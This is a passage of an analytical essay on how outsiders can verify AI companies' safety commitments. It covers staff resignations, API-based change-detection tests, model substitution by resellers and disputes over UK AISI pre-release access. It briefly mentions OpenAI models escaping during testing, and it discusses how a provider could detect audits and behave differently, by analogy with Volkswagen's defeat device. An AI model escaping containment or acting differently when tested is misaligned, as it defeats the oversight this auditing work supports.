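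David Robinson was better placed than Coxon to know whether a company had followed its own rules. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led transparency work on its safety team. According to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. On 3 October 2026 he announced in The Atlantic that he had quit.

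Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes Robinson as writing that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take enough care. Robinson wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises him as blaming the culture rather than a missing rule. The failure he pointed to, the escape of OpenAI's models during testing, was already public. The passages quoted in these press reports don't accuse OpenAI of breaking a particular commitment or publishing a false safety report.

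OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. A list of improvements is a reasonable reply to a complaint about carelessness, but this one gives outsiders no dates or results to check.

Robinson's restraint is weak evidence that the 12 reports were accurate. A person who had supervised false reports and then resigned over safety might well have said so, but would have had to admit a part in them and may have owed OpenAI confidentiality. Robinson could probably have done more to clarify the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex by explaining what the framework's drafters meant by the passage on internal safeguards.

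The day before Robinson's essay, the Wall Street Journal reported that three safety researchers had left OpenAI. The company said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, objected that it mattered a great deal what the information was. The dismissals are very important if it was evidence that OpenAI had broken a safety commitment, but irrelevant to those commitments if it was a training method. OpenAI's statement fits either case. Whatever the reason, the dismissals probably made the remaining staff more nervous about talking to outsiders.

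### How Bengio's call changes later departures

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter to AI researchers in the news site Transformer. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) argues that safety work inside the companies is failing to slow a dangerous race. It grants that there are real reasons to stay, including much better access to information and resources. Bengio offered LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI, as an alternative. He wrote that it needed people, and it had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany.

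The letter gives safety-minded employees a reason to leave companies that keep their promises as well as companies that don't. If the letter leads two more people to leave the team of 40 each quarter in either case, average quarterly departures become four at a compliant company and six at one in breach. The probability of five or more departures in a quarter is then 0.37 at the compliant company and 0.71 at the one in breach, so the likelihood ratio falls from 7 to 1.9. An outsider who initially put the probability of a breach at 0.2 would have raised it to 0.64 after seeing five or more departures before the letter, but would raise it only to 0.33 after the letter.

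These numbers are based on the assumption that people act on the letter, and its real effect may be much smaller. An outsider can look for that effect by comparing the rates at which safety staff leave different companies. If the rate rises at every frontier company after 8 October, the letter or the summer's incidents could explain the rise. If it rises at only one, a cause inside that company is more likely.

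The letter could also make later silence from staff less reassuring. If the people most willing to object have left, fewer remain who would notice and report a breach. A team with no departures in 2027 might be content, or it might consist of people who had already decided to stay whatever happened. The letter does little to weaken a specific allegation, because the date and the rule allegedly broken are just as easy to check whether or not Bengio persuaded the person to resign.

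### Evidence from other industries

Research on ordinary companies supports taking employees seriously as a source. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission did. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing responsibilities. The study covers only frauds that somebody exposed, so it can't show how often employees knew and said nothing.

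Anonymous reviews avoid some of that burden. Campbell and Shang (2021), in *Tone at the Bottom*, used reviews from Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers. They identified words that appeared more often in reviews of companies that were about to commit a violation than in reviews of similar companies that were not. They combined the word counts into an index of risk and tested it on data they had not used to build it. The index rose before misconduct and fell during periods of enforcement. Adding it to information on company size, performance, press coverage, industry and past violations improved predictions of violations. The index also predicted later complaints by whistleblowers. Zhou and Makridis, in *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction*, likewise found that adding employees' ratings to conventional financial data improved predictions of financial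 misconduct.

Campbell and Shang's summary doesn't give the number of law-abiding companies the index would wrongly flag, which an outsider would need to know before accusing anyone. Their method also learns from a long list of known violations. Nobody has such a list for confidential AI commitments, and there are only a handful of frontier companies to learn from. Their finding that general remarks about pressure and management help predict future misconduct carries over better to AI companies. Such remarks are especially informative over the longer term and at companies with little history of violations. This is a reason to treat Robinson's criticism of OpenAI's culture as a warning about future failures, even though it mentions no broken promise.

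More complaints can be a good sign, however. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined over a million internal hotline reports by employees of US public companies. They found that companies whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and paid about 20% less in settlements over the next three years. A likely explanation is that employees complain more when they expect managers to listen. An AI company whose staff argue openly, as Hubinger and Marks did, may therefore be healthier than one whose staff say nothing.

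Auditors are the closest parallel to a safety team, because their job is to check the company's claims. When an auditor resigns from a US public company, the company must announce it within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over its accounts. It must also ask the auditor to state in a letter whether the announcement is accurate. Share prices tend to fall after the announcement, though the drop reflects investors' fears more than the company's conduct.

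Even a resignation with a stated reason can leave the facts in dispute. Ernst & Young resigned as auditor of Super Micro, a maker of AI servers, in October 2024, saying it was unwilling to be associated with the management's financial statements. The shares fell by about a third in a day. In December a special committee set up by Super Micro's board reported that it had found no evidence of misconduct by management. Investors could at least compare the two accounts. No rule like the one for auditors requires an AI company to give a reason when its head of safety leaves, or asks the person leaving to confirm it.

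## What can be measured through a model's API?

Outsiders can get a model's answers more easily than they can get information from former employees, who choose what to share and are further limited by confidentiality agreements. AI companies sell access to their models through an API, an interface that lets customers send text to a model and receive its answers. Anyone with an ordinary account can ask the same question every hour and record the answers. If the answers start to follow a different pattern, something in the system has probably changed.

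This kind of evidence bears only on promises about the model that customers use.

| Promise | What an outsider could measure | What else the outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| The released model is the one that testers examined | Whether the two versions answer alike | A record of the tested version's answers |
| The company won't change the model after release without notice | Whether today's answers differ from those on launch day | Measurements from launch day |
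| A stated safeguard is running | How often it blocks the requests it should block | The exact wording of the promise |
| The company protects its model weights from thieves | Nothing | Access to the company |
| The company monitors its own staff's use of the model | Nothing | Access to the company |
| A government institute had the model before release | Nothing | The institute's records |

Outsiders can rarely check whether a company released the version that testers examined, because they never had that version. The testers could check by saving the version's answers and asking the same questions again on release day. A mismatch wouldn't prove a breach, because CAISI often tests versions with fewer safeguards, so some answers would differ even if the company had kept its commitments.

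A safeguard is easier to check if the company has committed to a number. Suppose a company says that a filter blocks at least 99% of a certain kind of request, and an outsider sends 100 of them. If the claim is true, the probability that five or more get through is about 0.003, so five failures would be strong evidence against it. If the filter blocks all 100, the true failure rate is probably below 3%, which is weaker than the company's claim of 1% or less.

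API users can't tell which safeguard blocked a request. SecureBio detected the drop in refusals by an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra only because OpenAI had switched off its separate filters for the test. With the filters on, an ordinary customer probably wouldn't have noticed the drop.

### Token log probabilities

The most sensitive tests use numbers that the model calculates before it writes anything. A language model produces text one token at a time, and a token is a word or part of a word. For every token i in its vocabulary, the model computes a score z_i and converts the scores into probabilities:

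P(i) = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.5, the top-scoring token's probability rises to 0.87, and at temperatures close to zero the model picks it practically every time. A log probability is the natural logarithm of the probability at a temperature of 1, so the three log probabilities are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41.

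An ordinary answer shows only which token the model sampled. Estimating the 0.67 probability from answers alone, with a standard error of 0.01, would take about 2,200 answers. An API that returns log probabilities gives the figure in one reply.

Many APIs don't return log probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) got them from 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers. (An endpoint is one provider's version of one model.) *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI returned log probabilities for up to 20 tokens and Anthropic returned none.

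### Tracking one token

Even an unchanged model returns slightly different log probabilities for identical requests. Providers process many customers' requests together, which affects how the computer rounds its calculations, and they may send successive requests to different chips. Chauvin and colleagues therefore compare averages. Their test, which they presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, works as follows:

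1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Do this N times in each of two periods.
2. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest value on that list.
3. Average each token's log probability over each period, giving a_i for the earlier period and b_i for the later one.
4. Calculate S, the average gap over all m tokens: S = (1/m) × Σ |a_i − b_i|.
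5. Shuffle all 2N replies into two random groups, recalculate S, and repeat many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an S at least as large as the real one.

If 10 shuffles in 1,000 produce a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01. A gap that large would be unusual if nothing had changed.

To measure the test's sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Some alterations were tiny, such as a single step of fine-tuning (further training on new examples). The researchers compared their test with two older approaches, using ten samples per prompt from each version.

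| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Scores on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of text distributions | 0.670 | $146 |

AUC is the probability that a comparison involving an altered model gets a higher score than a comparison of the original with itself. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect test would get 1. The margin over the algebra questions could be due to chance, because the confidence intervals overlap, but the difference in cost is very large. The one-token test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods were worse at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources and changes the weights far less.

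Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints hourly for more than four months. Because they couldn't confirm when a model had really changed, they set a strict threshold: S had to exceed 1.0 and be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

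None of the 37 changes was on the 19 endpoints that OpenAI itself ran, which the researchers watched for a combined 6.9 years. If these endpoints had changed at the study's average rate of 0.86 times a year, the probability of seeing no changes would be e^(−0.86 × 6.9), or about 0.003. OpenAI's endpoints were therefore probably more stable than most, at least against changes large enough to pass the threshold. This is modest evidence that OpenAI served these models consistently, but it covers only 2025 and doesn't concern any particular safety promise.

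A test that detects a change doesn't show what caused it. New chips, revised hidden instructions and a retrained model can all shift the same measurements. At one provider, Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, so the researchers suspected a superficial change in how the provider turned tokens into text.

API access can also become more limited. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through OpenRouter. One-token requests no longer worked there, though they still worked on OpenAI's own API.

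### Prompts on the border

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, describes a method for APIs that return only text. The method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), searches for prompts where two tokens tie for the highest score. At a temperature of zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time, but when two tokens tie, tiny rounding differences decide between them, so the first token varies. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie, and the first token stops varying.

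They also proved why ties are so useful. For a small change to the model, the squared signal-to-noise ratio contains 1/T², where T is the temperature, times a measure of how much the choice of token varies. As the temperature approaches zero, if one token is clearly ahead, that variation vanishes faster than 1/T² grows, so the ratio falls to zero. In a tie, the variation remains and the ratio grows without limit.

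The method has four steps:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature, and keep those that produce more than one first token.
2. Send each of these border prompts 50 times, to establish how often each token appears.
3. Later, send each border prompt a few more times.
4. Compare the tokens from the two periods.

The simplest rule is to report a change if a token appears in one period but never in the other. If two tokens tie and the model hasn't changed, the probability of a false alarm after n later answers is about 2 × (1/2)^n, which is 0.25 for three answers and 0.002 for ten. The rule would almost never miss a real change that leaves a single top token, because 50 earlier answers are nearly certain to include both tokens.

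To save money, Chauvin and colleagues used only three later answers to each of five prompts. For each prompt, they added up the sizes of the changes in the tokens' frequencies and halved the total, so a shift from an even split between two tokens to a single token gives 0.5. They then averaged the results across the prompts. In laboratory tests with altered models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best older method using only text reached 0.61 at the same cost. B3IT's AUC for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87.

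The researchers found border prompts on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. One of these confirms that the method can detect real replacements, because the provider Together AI had announced in its public log that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 now went to a different, larger model.

The survey of 131 endpoints excluded any with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, which probably ruled out the leading companies' flagship models. Some endpoints also hide the reasoning a model writes before its answer, so the outsider can't see the first token. Two of the 131 failed for that reason. B3IT is promising for frontier models, but these results don't show how well it works on them.

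### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

The methods so far compare an endpoint with its own past, so they can't show whether the provider was serving the right model in the first place. To check that, the outsider needs a trusted copy of the model to compare with the endpoint.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare an API's answers with those from a copy of the model on their own computer. For each of 100 prompts from real conversations, they get one answer from the API and 100 from the copy. They score each answer by finding each token's position in the copy's list of possible next tokens, ordered from most to least likely, and averaging the logarithms of those positions. If the API's answer scores higher than 73 of the 100 local answers, its rank is 0.73.

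If the API serves the same model, each rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. To see whether the n ranks are spread evenly enough, the researchers sort them from lowest to highest, r_1 to r_n, and calculate the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i)²

A large ω² means the ranks bunch together. The test detects a difference if identical models would produce a value that large less than 5% of the time.

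A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. Zhu and colleagues averaged the power over every possible share of substituted answers, from none to all. The average was 0.39 to 0.64 for versions of the models compressed to 4 bits per weight, but only 0.05 to 0.13 for milder compression to 8 bits, so the test missed most of the milder cases. It was 0.86 to 0.90 when the researchers added hidden instructions meant to make the model ignore its safety training. A loss of safeguards can therefore be easier to detect than compression done to save money.

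Another approach compares whole collections of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave 25 prompts to a reference model and to an API, with an average of ten answers per prompt. They measured how similar two answers to the same prompt were by counting the positions where both had the same token. Write P for the reference and Q for the API. The distance between the two is:

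(average similarity within P) + (average similarity within Q) − 2 × (average similarity between P and Q)

If P and Q are the same model, an answer from P is, on average, as similar to one from Q as to another from P, so the distance is about zero. If the average similarity is 0.30 within P, 0.32 within Q and 0.25 between them, the distance is 0.30 + 0.32 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.12. Shuffling the answers between P and Q, as in log probability tracking, tests whether a distance that large could be due to chance.

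The test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and models with a hidden watermark in their text, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's open-weight Llama models, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 gave a different pattern of answers from Meta's published weights.

Both approaches work best for open-weight models. Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has a trusted copy of their closed models, so outsiders can only compare each service's current answers with its earlier ones.

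### Why subtle changes are hard to see

Cai and colleagues tested how reliable these methods are. They trained programs to tell a compressed model's text from the original's, but accuracy stayed at around 50%, no better than guessing. An earlier study had used similar programs to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Ordinary exams were also little help. On a broad knowledge test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% and its compressed version scored 77.8%.

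Two answers from the same model differ because each token is chosen partly at random. A good compression may change the text by less than this, so an outsider can't detect it without collecting a great many answers. In tests by Cai and colleagues, the text-distribution test's power fell below 0.2 for the smaller models. When only a fifth of the answers came from a compressed model, the test did no better than chance even on the larger ones. The median of 77.4% that Gao's team reported is therefore a poor guide to the chance of catching a subtle or partial substitution.

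Log probabilities are more sensitive, so they also change with ordinary differences in software and hardware. Cai and colleagues ran the same model with different software and on two generations of Nvidia chips, and the log probabilities began to differ within the first few tokens. Comparing an endpoint with its own past average avoids part of this problem, because that average already includes normal variation. But it doesn't help when the company moves the model to new chips.

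Honest providers also affect the text when they set their own temperature, discourage repetition or add a system prompt (instructions that the customer doesn't see). *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested unchanged models with added system prompts. The text-distribution test wrongly indicated a different model 67% of the time, compared with 53% for the rank-based test and 7% for the paper's own test. That last test looks at which tool a model picks when several would do the job equally well, such as three calendar programs. System prompts affect that choice less than they affect wording.

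*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, 2026) reports the same problem with a text test that needs 250 requests. Changing a provider's settings could produce a positive result even though the model was the same.

A more cautious test can allow for these differences, but it detects less. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, recalibrated the rank-based and text-distribution tests to tolerate a wide range of legitimate settings. With 200 requests, neither test then had any power to detect a provider that answered 10% of requests with another model. The company's own method first corrects for shifts that affect every answer, then counts the individual answers that still look very unlikely. It raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on each of 26 honest endpoints. It detected 13 of 16 substitutions at least 69% of the time each, but missed one of the other three completely.

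### The audit of unofficial resellers

Differences are easier to find when a seller delivers an entirely different model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers, which offer access to well-known models at lower prices or in countries where the developers don't sell them. They found that 187 research papers had used 17 such services, and they tested eight models on each of three services, for a total of 24 endpoints.

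The researchers asked each of the 24 endpoints questions designed to distinguish models, and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints, or 46%, failed this identity check. On two services, the model sold as GPT-5 most closely resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open-weight model. In a trial where the researchers knew which models they were testing, the check was 96% accurate. At that rate, about one of the 24 results would be wrong, so errors in the method can't explain 11 failures.

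These results concern resellers, not the AI companies. The researchers used the official APIs of OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek as the baseline, and the official endpoints all passed the identity check. The 46% figure is therefore not evidence that OpenAI or Google swaps models.

The audit also found that a model can pass an identity check and still perform differently from the original. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the check, but they scored about 37% on a medical exam, against 84% for Google's own version. An outsider who wants to know whether a safeguard works should therefore test it directly, even after confirming which model is running.

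### How many alarms are real?

Cheap tests let an outsider monitor many endpoints, but running more tests produces more false alarms. If they check 100 endpoints every day with a test that wrongly reports a change 1% of the time, they will get an average of one false alarm a day, or 365 a year, even if no company changes anything.

If real changes happen at the rate found in the log probability study, 0.86 per endpoint per year, the 100 endpoints would have about 86 real changes a year. Even if the test detected all of them, only 86 of the year's 451 alarms, or 19%, would be real. The share would be even lower for a company whose endpoints rarely change.

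If the errors were independent, requiring a positive result on two days running would cut the false-alarm rate to 1 in 10,000, or fewer than four false alarms a year, and about 96% of the alarms would be real. But errors on neighbouring days may well share a cause, such as a busy week at the data centre. This is one reason to require a longer-lasting shift. B3IT counted a change only if the old pattern and the new one each lasted at least four days.

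### A change, an undisclosed change and a breach

Even a real alarm shows only that the pattern of the model's answers has changed. The change is undisclosed if the company didn't tell its customers. It is a breach only if the company had promised not to make it, or had promised to announce it or test the new version first and didn't. Companies that keep their promises also update their models, so an alarm that is strong evidence of a change may have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for a breach.

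Together AI disclosed the replacement in its log, but customers who never read the log would not have known about it. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* fairly describes the change as silent but publicly announced.

A change can also be an accident. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the faults went undetected for weeks. An outside monitor might have noticed the effect sooner, but couldn't have told a fault from a deliberate swap. The same year, Grok ran on the social network X with altered hidden instructions three times. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the alterations and a bad update for the other. If xAI had promised to control who could edit those instructions, the alterations would also have been evidence about whether it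 kept that promise.

### ChatGPT's model switching

In September 2025, ChatGPT users discovered that the app was moving some of their conversations to a different model from the one they had chosen. They found the model's name, "gpt-5-chat-safety", in technical data that came with the replies. The name was much stronger evidence than a statistical test would have given.

Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, explained the switching on 28 September in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). He wrote that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system for "sensitive and emotional topics". He said that the system routed each message separately, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

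OpenAI had partly disclosed the plan on 2 September, when its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had picked. It gave the example of a user showing signs of "acute distress". The Decoder noted that Turley's explanation covered a wider range of conversations.

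Lex (2025), a critical user, argued in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* that the real range was wider still. Lex examined 48 exchanges with a chatbot persona called Nexus. A plain request to condense a reply stayed with the chosen model, but a similar request that began by praising Nexus went to the safety model. This suggests that friendly remarks could trigger the switch, but one pair of messages from one user can't show how often that happened. Lex also overstates the case by calling the router undisclosed, given the announcement on 2 September.

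Subscribers complained that they were paying for a choice of model but being switched to another. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that they couldn't turn the switching off and that it wasn't clear when it happened. These are reasonable complaints about a product, but they don't show that OpenAI broke a safety commitment. The switch was itself a safeguard, so anyone monitoring ChatGPT for unannounced changes might have raised an alarm because OpenAI was doing what it had said it would do for people in distress.

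### When a product can recognize a test

All these measurements assume that the outsider gets the same service as everyone else. Cai and colleagues warn that a provider could recognize an audit and treat it differently. They don't report any cases of this, but it has happened in another industry.

In 2013, West Virginia University researchers working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, used portable instruments to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. They reported in May 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had met the limit in a laboratory run by California's air regulator. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the instruments and driving conditions were unlikely to fully explain the Volkswagens' high emissions.

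Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested again and still found excessive emissions. In September 2015, while American regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 diesel models, Volkswagen admitted that its software detected official tests and ran the emission controls fully only during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

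The laboratory had measured the emissions correctly, but only under test conditions. Road measurements revealed the difference because they were taken in everyday use. An outsider can likewise compare an AI model's results on well-known tests with its answers to ordinary customers' questions. A large difference would justify asking the company for an explanation, though the model may also do better on well-known tests because their questions have leaked into its training data.

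The rank-based test already uses ordinary questions from real conversations and asks the API each one only once, partly to make the requests resemble normal traffic. Zhu and colleagues say they haven't tried it against a provider that knows exactly how it works. Cai's team put more hope in secure hardware that certifies which model is running, but a company would have to agree to install it.

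## Did companies give the UK institute the early access they promised?

Outsiders have to rely on announcements, omissions and people willing to talk to find out whether a government institute had access to a model before the public did, because the model's answers can't show this. Between 2023 and 2026, they concluded three times from such evidence that AI companies had withheld models from UK AISI. Enough information came out later to check parts of their reasoning.

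Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it can test only what they agree to provide.

### What Rishi Sunak announced in 2023

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced there that governments and AI companies had agreed to "work together on testing the safety of new AI models" before release. Press coverage named the companies as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. According to UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023), the new institute would test the models, but it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

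Neither the government nor the companies published the undertaking in full. The government's press release was vaguer than Sunak's speech. According to the press release, governments and companies "recognised" that both had a crucial role in testing models before and after deployment, including by collaborating on tests of next-generation models.

The companies may have promised to give the British institute every important model before launch. Or they may have promised to let some government test their models, in which case American testing might have been enough. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* mentions a partnership with the US institute on safety testing, so the two governments planned to cooperate. A third possibility is that the companies agreed only to collaborate on testing in general, which a single joint project would have satisfied.

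### Politico's report and the insiders who disputed it

In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the companies had not given the institute early access. Citing four people close to the matter, it wrote that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models that the institute had not been able to test. Anthropic had released Claude 3 in March, also without the institute testing it first. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the report, only London-based Google DeepMind had shared a model before deployment.

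The companies did not contradict this in their replies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", but said Anthropic was working with the institute on how to do it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy a different tester in every country, and said Meta's main relationship was with the US institute.

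These replies are weak evidence that the companies made the promise. Some observers reasonably argued that a company that had promised nothing could simply have said so, but a company still negotiating with the British government had a good reason not to contradict the prime minister in public, even if he had exaggerated. Others thought the companies should have corrected a belief they knew to be widespread. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the companies broke a promise.

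A commenter on an online forum later disputed Politico's report, saying they had heard privately from people at the institute and at either OpenAI or Anthropic that it was "very wrong" and that DeepMind was not the only company sharing models early. These people reportedly couldn't say more because information about unreleased models was secret.

This is hearsay, and readers can't find out who the insiders were, what they had seen or whether the commenter repeated them accurately. Both organisations also had an interest in looking cooperative. Politico's sources were anonymous too, but a newspaper normally checks who its sources are, and none of the quoted companies denied the main claim. Suppose an outsider gave the report a 0.8 probability of being right, and thought insiders would be half as likely to dispute an accurate report as a mistaken one. The insiders' dispute would then lower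 the odds that the report was right from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, and the probability from 0.8 to 0.67.

The two accounts may also describe different models. In June 2024 Anthropic announced that the institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. If those tests were already being arranged when the insiders spoke, then even if Claude 3 had gone untested, the insiders could truthfully have said that another company was sharing a model, and would have had to keep its name secret.

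The two institutes' joint reports from the end of that year show that early access existed by then, but they don't show that it existed in April. OpenAI's card for GPT-4o, a model released in May, doesn't mention either institute, but its later card for o1 does. This difference slightly supports Politico's account.

Politico was therefore probably right about most of the models released in early 2024. But without seeing the text of the commitment, outsiders can't tell whether any company broke its word.

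### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The next dispute concerned a promise whose text was public. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), the signatories promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments, and to disclose whether outside organisations, such as government institutes, had taken part in testing.

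Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and said the model beat competitors by "meaningful margins". It published no model card that day, but released a six-page card about three weeks later and a longer report in late June. When a journalist asked whether governments had tested the model, Google did not answer at first.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of a "failure to honour" its Seoul commitments and "a troubling breach of trust". PauseAI UK, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, organised the letter. The signatories complained about the delay, the lack of detail on outside testing and Google's refusal to confirm whether bodies such as UK AISI had taken part.

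Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the model's release on 25 March. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent checks by UK AISI and others "as part of our development process", with Gemini 2.5 "no exception". Anyone who read only the Fortune statement would probably have concluded that the institute tested the model before launch.

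The critics' suspicion about access was correct. Google's admission, which came 157 days after the release, is strong evidence because it was against the company's interest. It also makes it less likely that Google's earlier silence had an innocent explanation, such as a confidentiality agreement that forbade it to mention the institute. Under such an agreement, Google would have needed permission to name the institute to two magazines in August.

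Google's reply to Fortune could still be accurate in a narrow sense, if "development" continued until the final version was ready. An outsider judging such a statement should ask for the date the institute received the model, because in this case the institute did test it, but not before the public could use it.

### What the Seoul commitments required

The critics made three complaints, and the wording supports them to different degrees.

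The complaint that UK AISI got access late was the most newsworthy, but it has the least support. Nolan describes a commitment to disclose whether governments took part in testing, which doesn't require that they take part. Google could have kept that commitment by saying on launch day that no government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 2023 announcement at Bletchley Park may have required more, but its full terms are unknown.

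The complaint about disclosure is stronger. The Seoul promise covered disclosing governments' involvement, and people had been using the model for five months before Google disclosed when the institute got it. But the commitment as described doesn't settle how specific the disclosure has to be. A general remark about "external testers" might be enough on a lenient reading, but the parliamentarians wanted the names of the agencies and the exact testing dates. Their request suggests that the promise didn't clearly include those details.

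Whether Google reported late depends on when a model counts as deployed. Google first labelled the March version experimental, then a preview. In May it said a more detailed technical report would come with the final version of the Gemini 2.5 Pro family. Google had a decent defence if the duty to report begins with the final version. But if it begins when the public gets access, Google reported nothing for the first three weeks and published the more detailed report only after about three months.

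It can be reasonable to release a preview before writing a full report, because a company may want a few hundred people to try the model and find faults first, and a report on an unfinished version could soon be out of date. This argument works best when access is limited, but anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a harmful answer does just as much harm when the model is labelled "experimental". The company also chooses the label, so it could postpone its report for as long as it liked. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, September 2025) reported similar worries among civil society groups that Google DeepMind was failing to meet its commitments by releasing models in a new way.

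The critics' reading fits the purpose of public reporting better, since the people who need the information are those already using the model. But the parliamentarians asked Google in their letter to define deployment as the moment when a model becomes publicly accessible, which they would not have needed to do if the commitments had already contained that definition. Outsiders could safely conclude that Google reported late by any ordinary standard, but whether it broke the Seoul commitments depended on a definition that the two sides didn't share.

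### Why Mythos 5.1 did not go to Britain

By 2026, UK AISI got early access routinely enough that an exception was news. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly because of its hacking abilities. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and that it published its findings six days after the announcement.

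Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had not given the model to UK AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relayed the newspaper's account that Anthropic had "declined" to submit it while giving access to similar American organisations. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) also described this as Anthropic's decision. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic, which would have been true with or without access to this model.

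There were already signs that the American government might be responsible. The US commerce secretary had directed Anthropic on 12 June to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The government later lifted the restriction. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's launch announcement said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations and that the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government to expand access".

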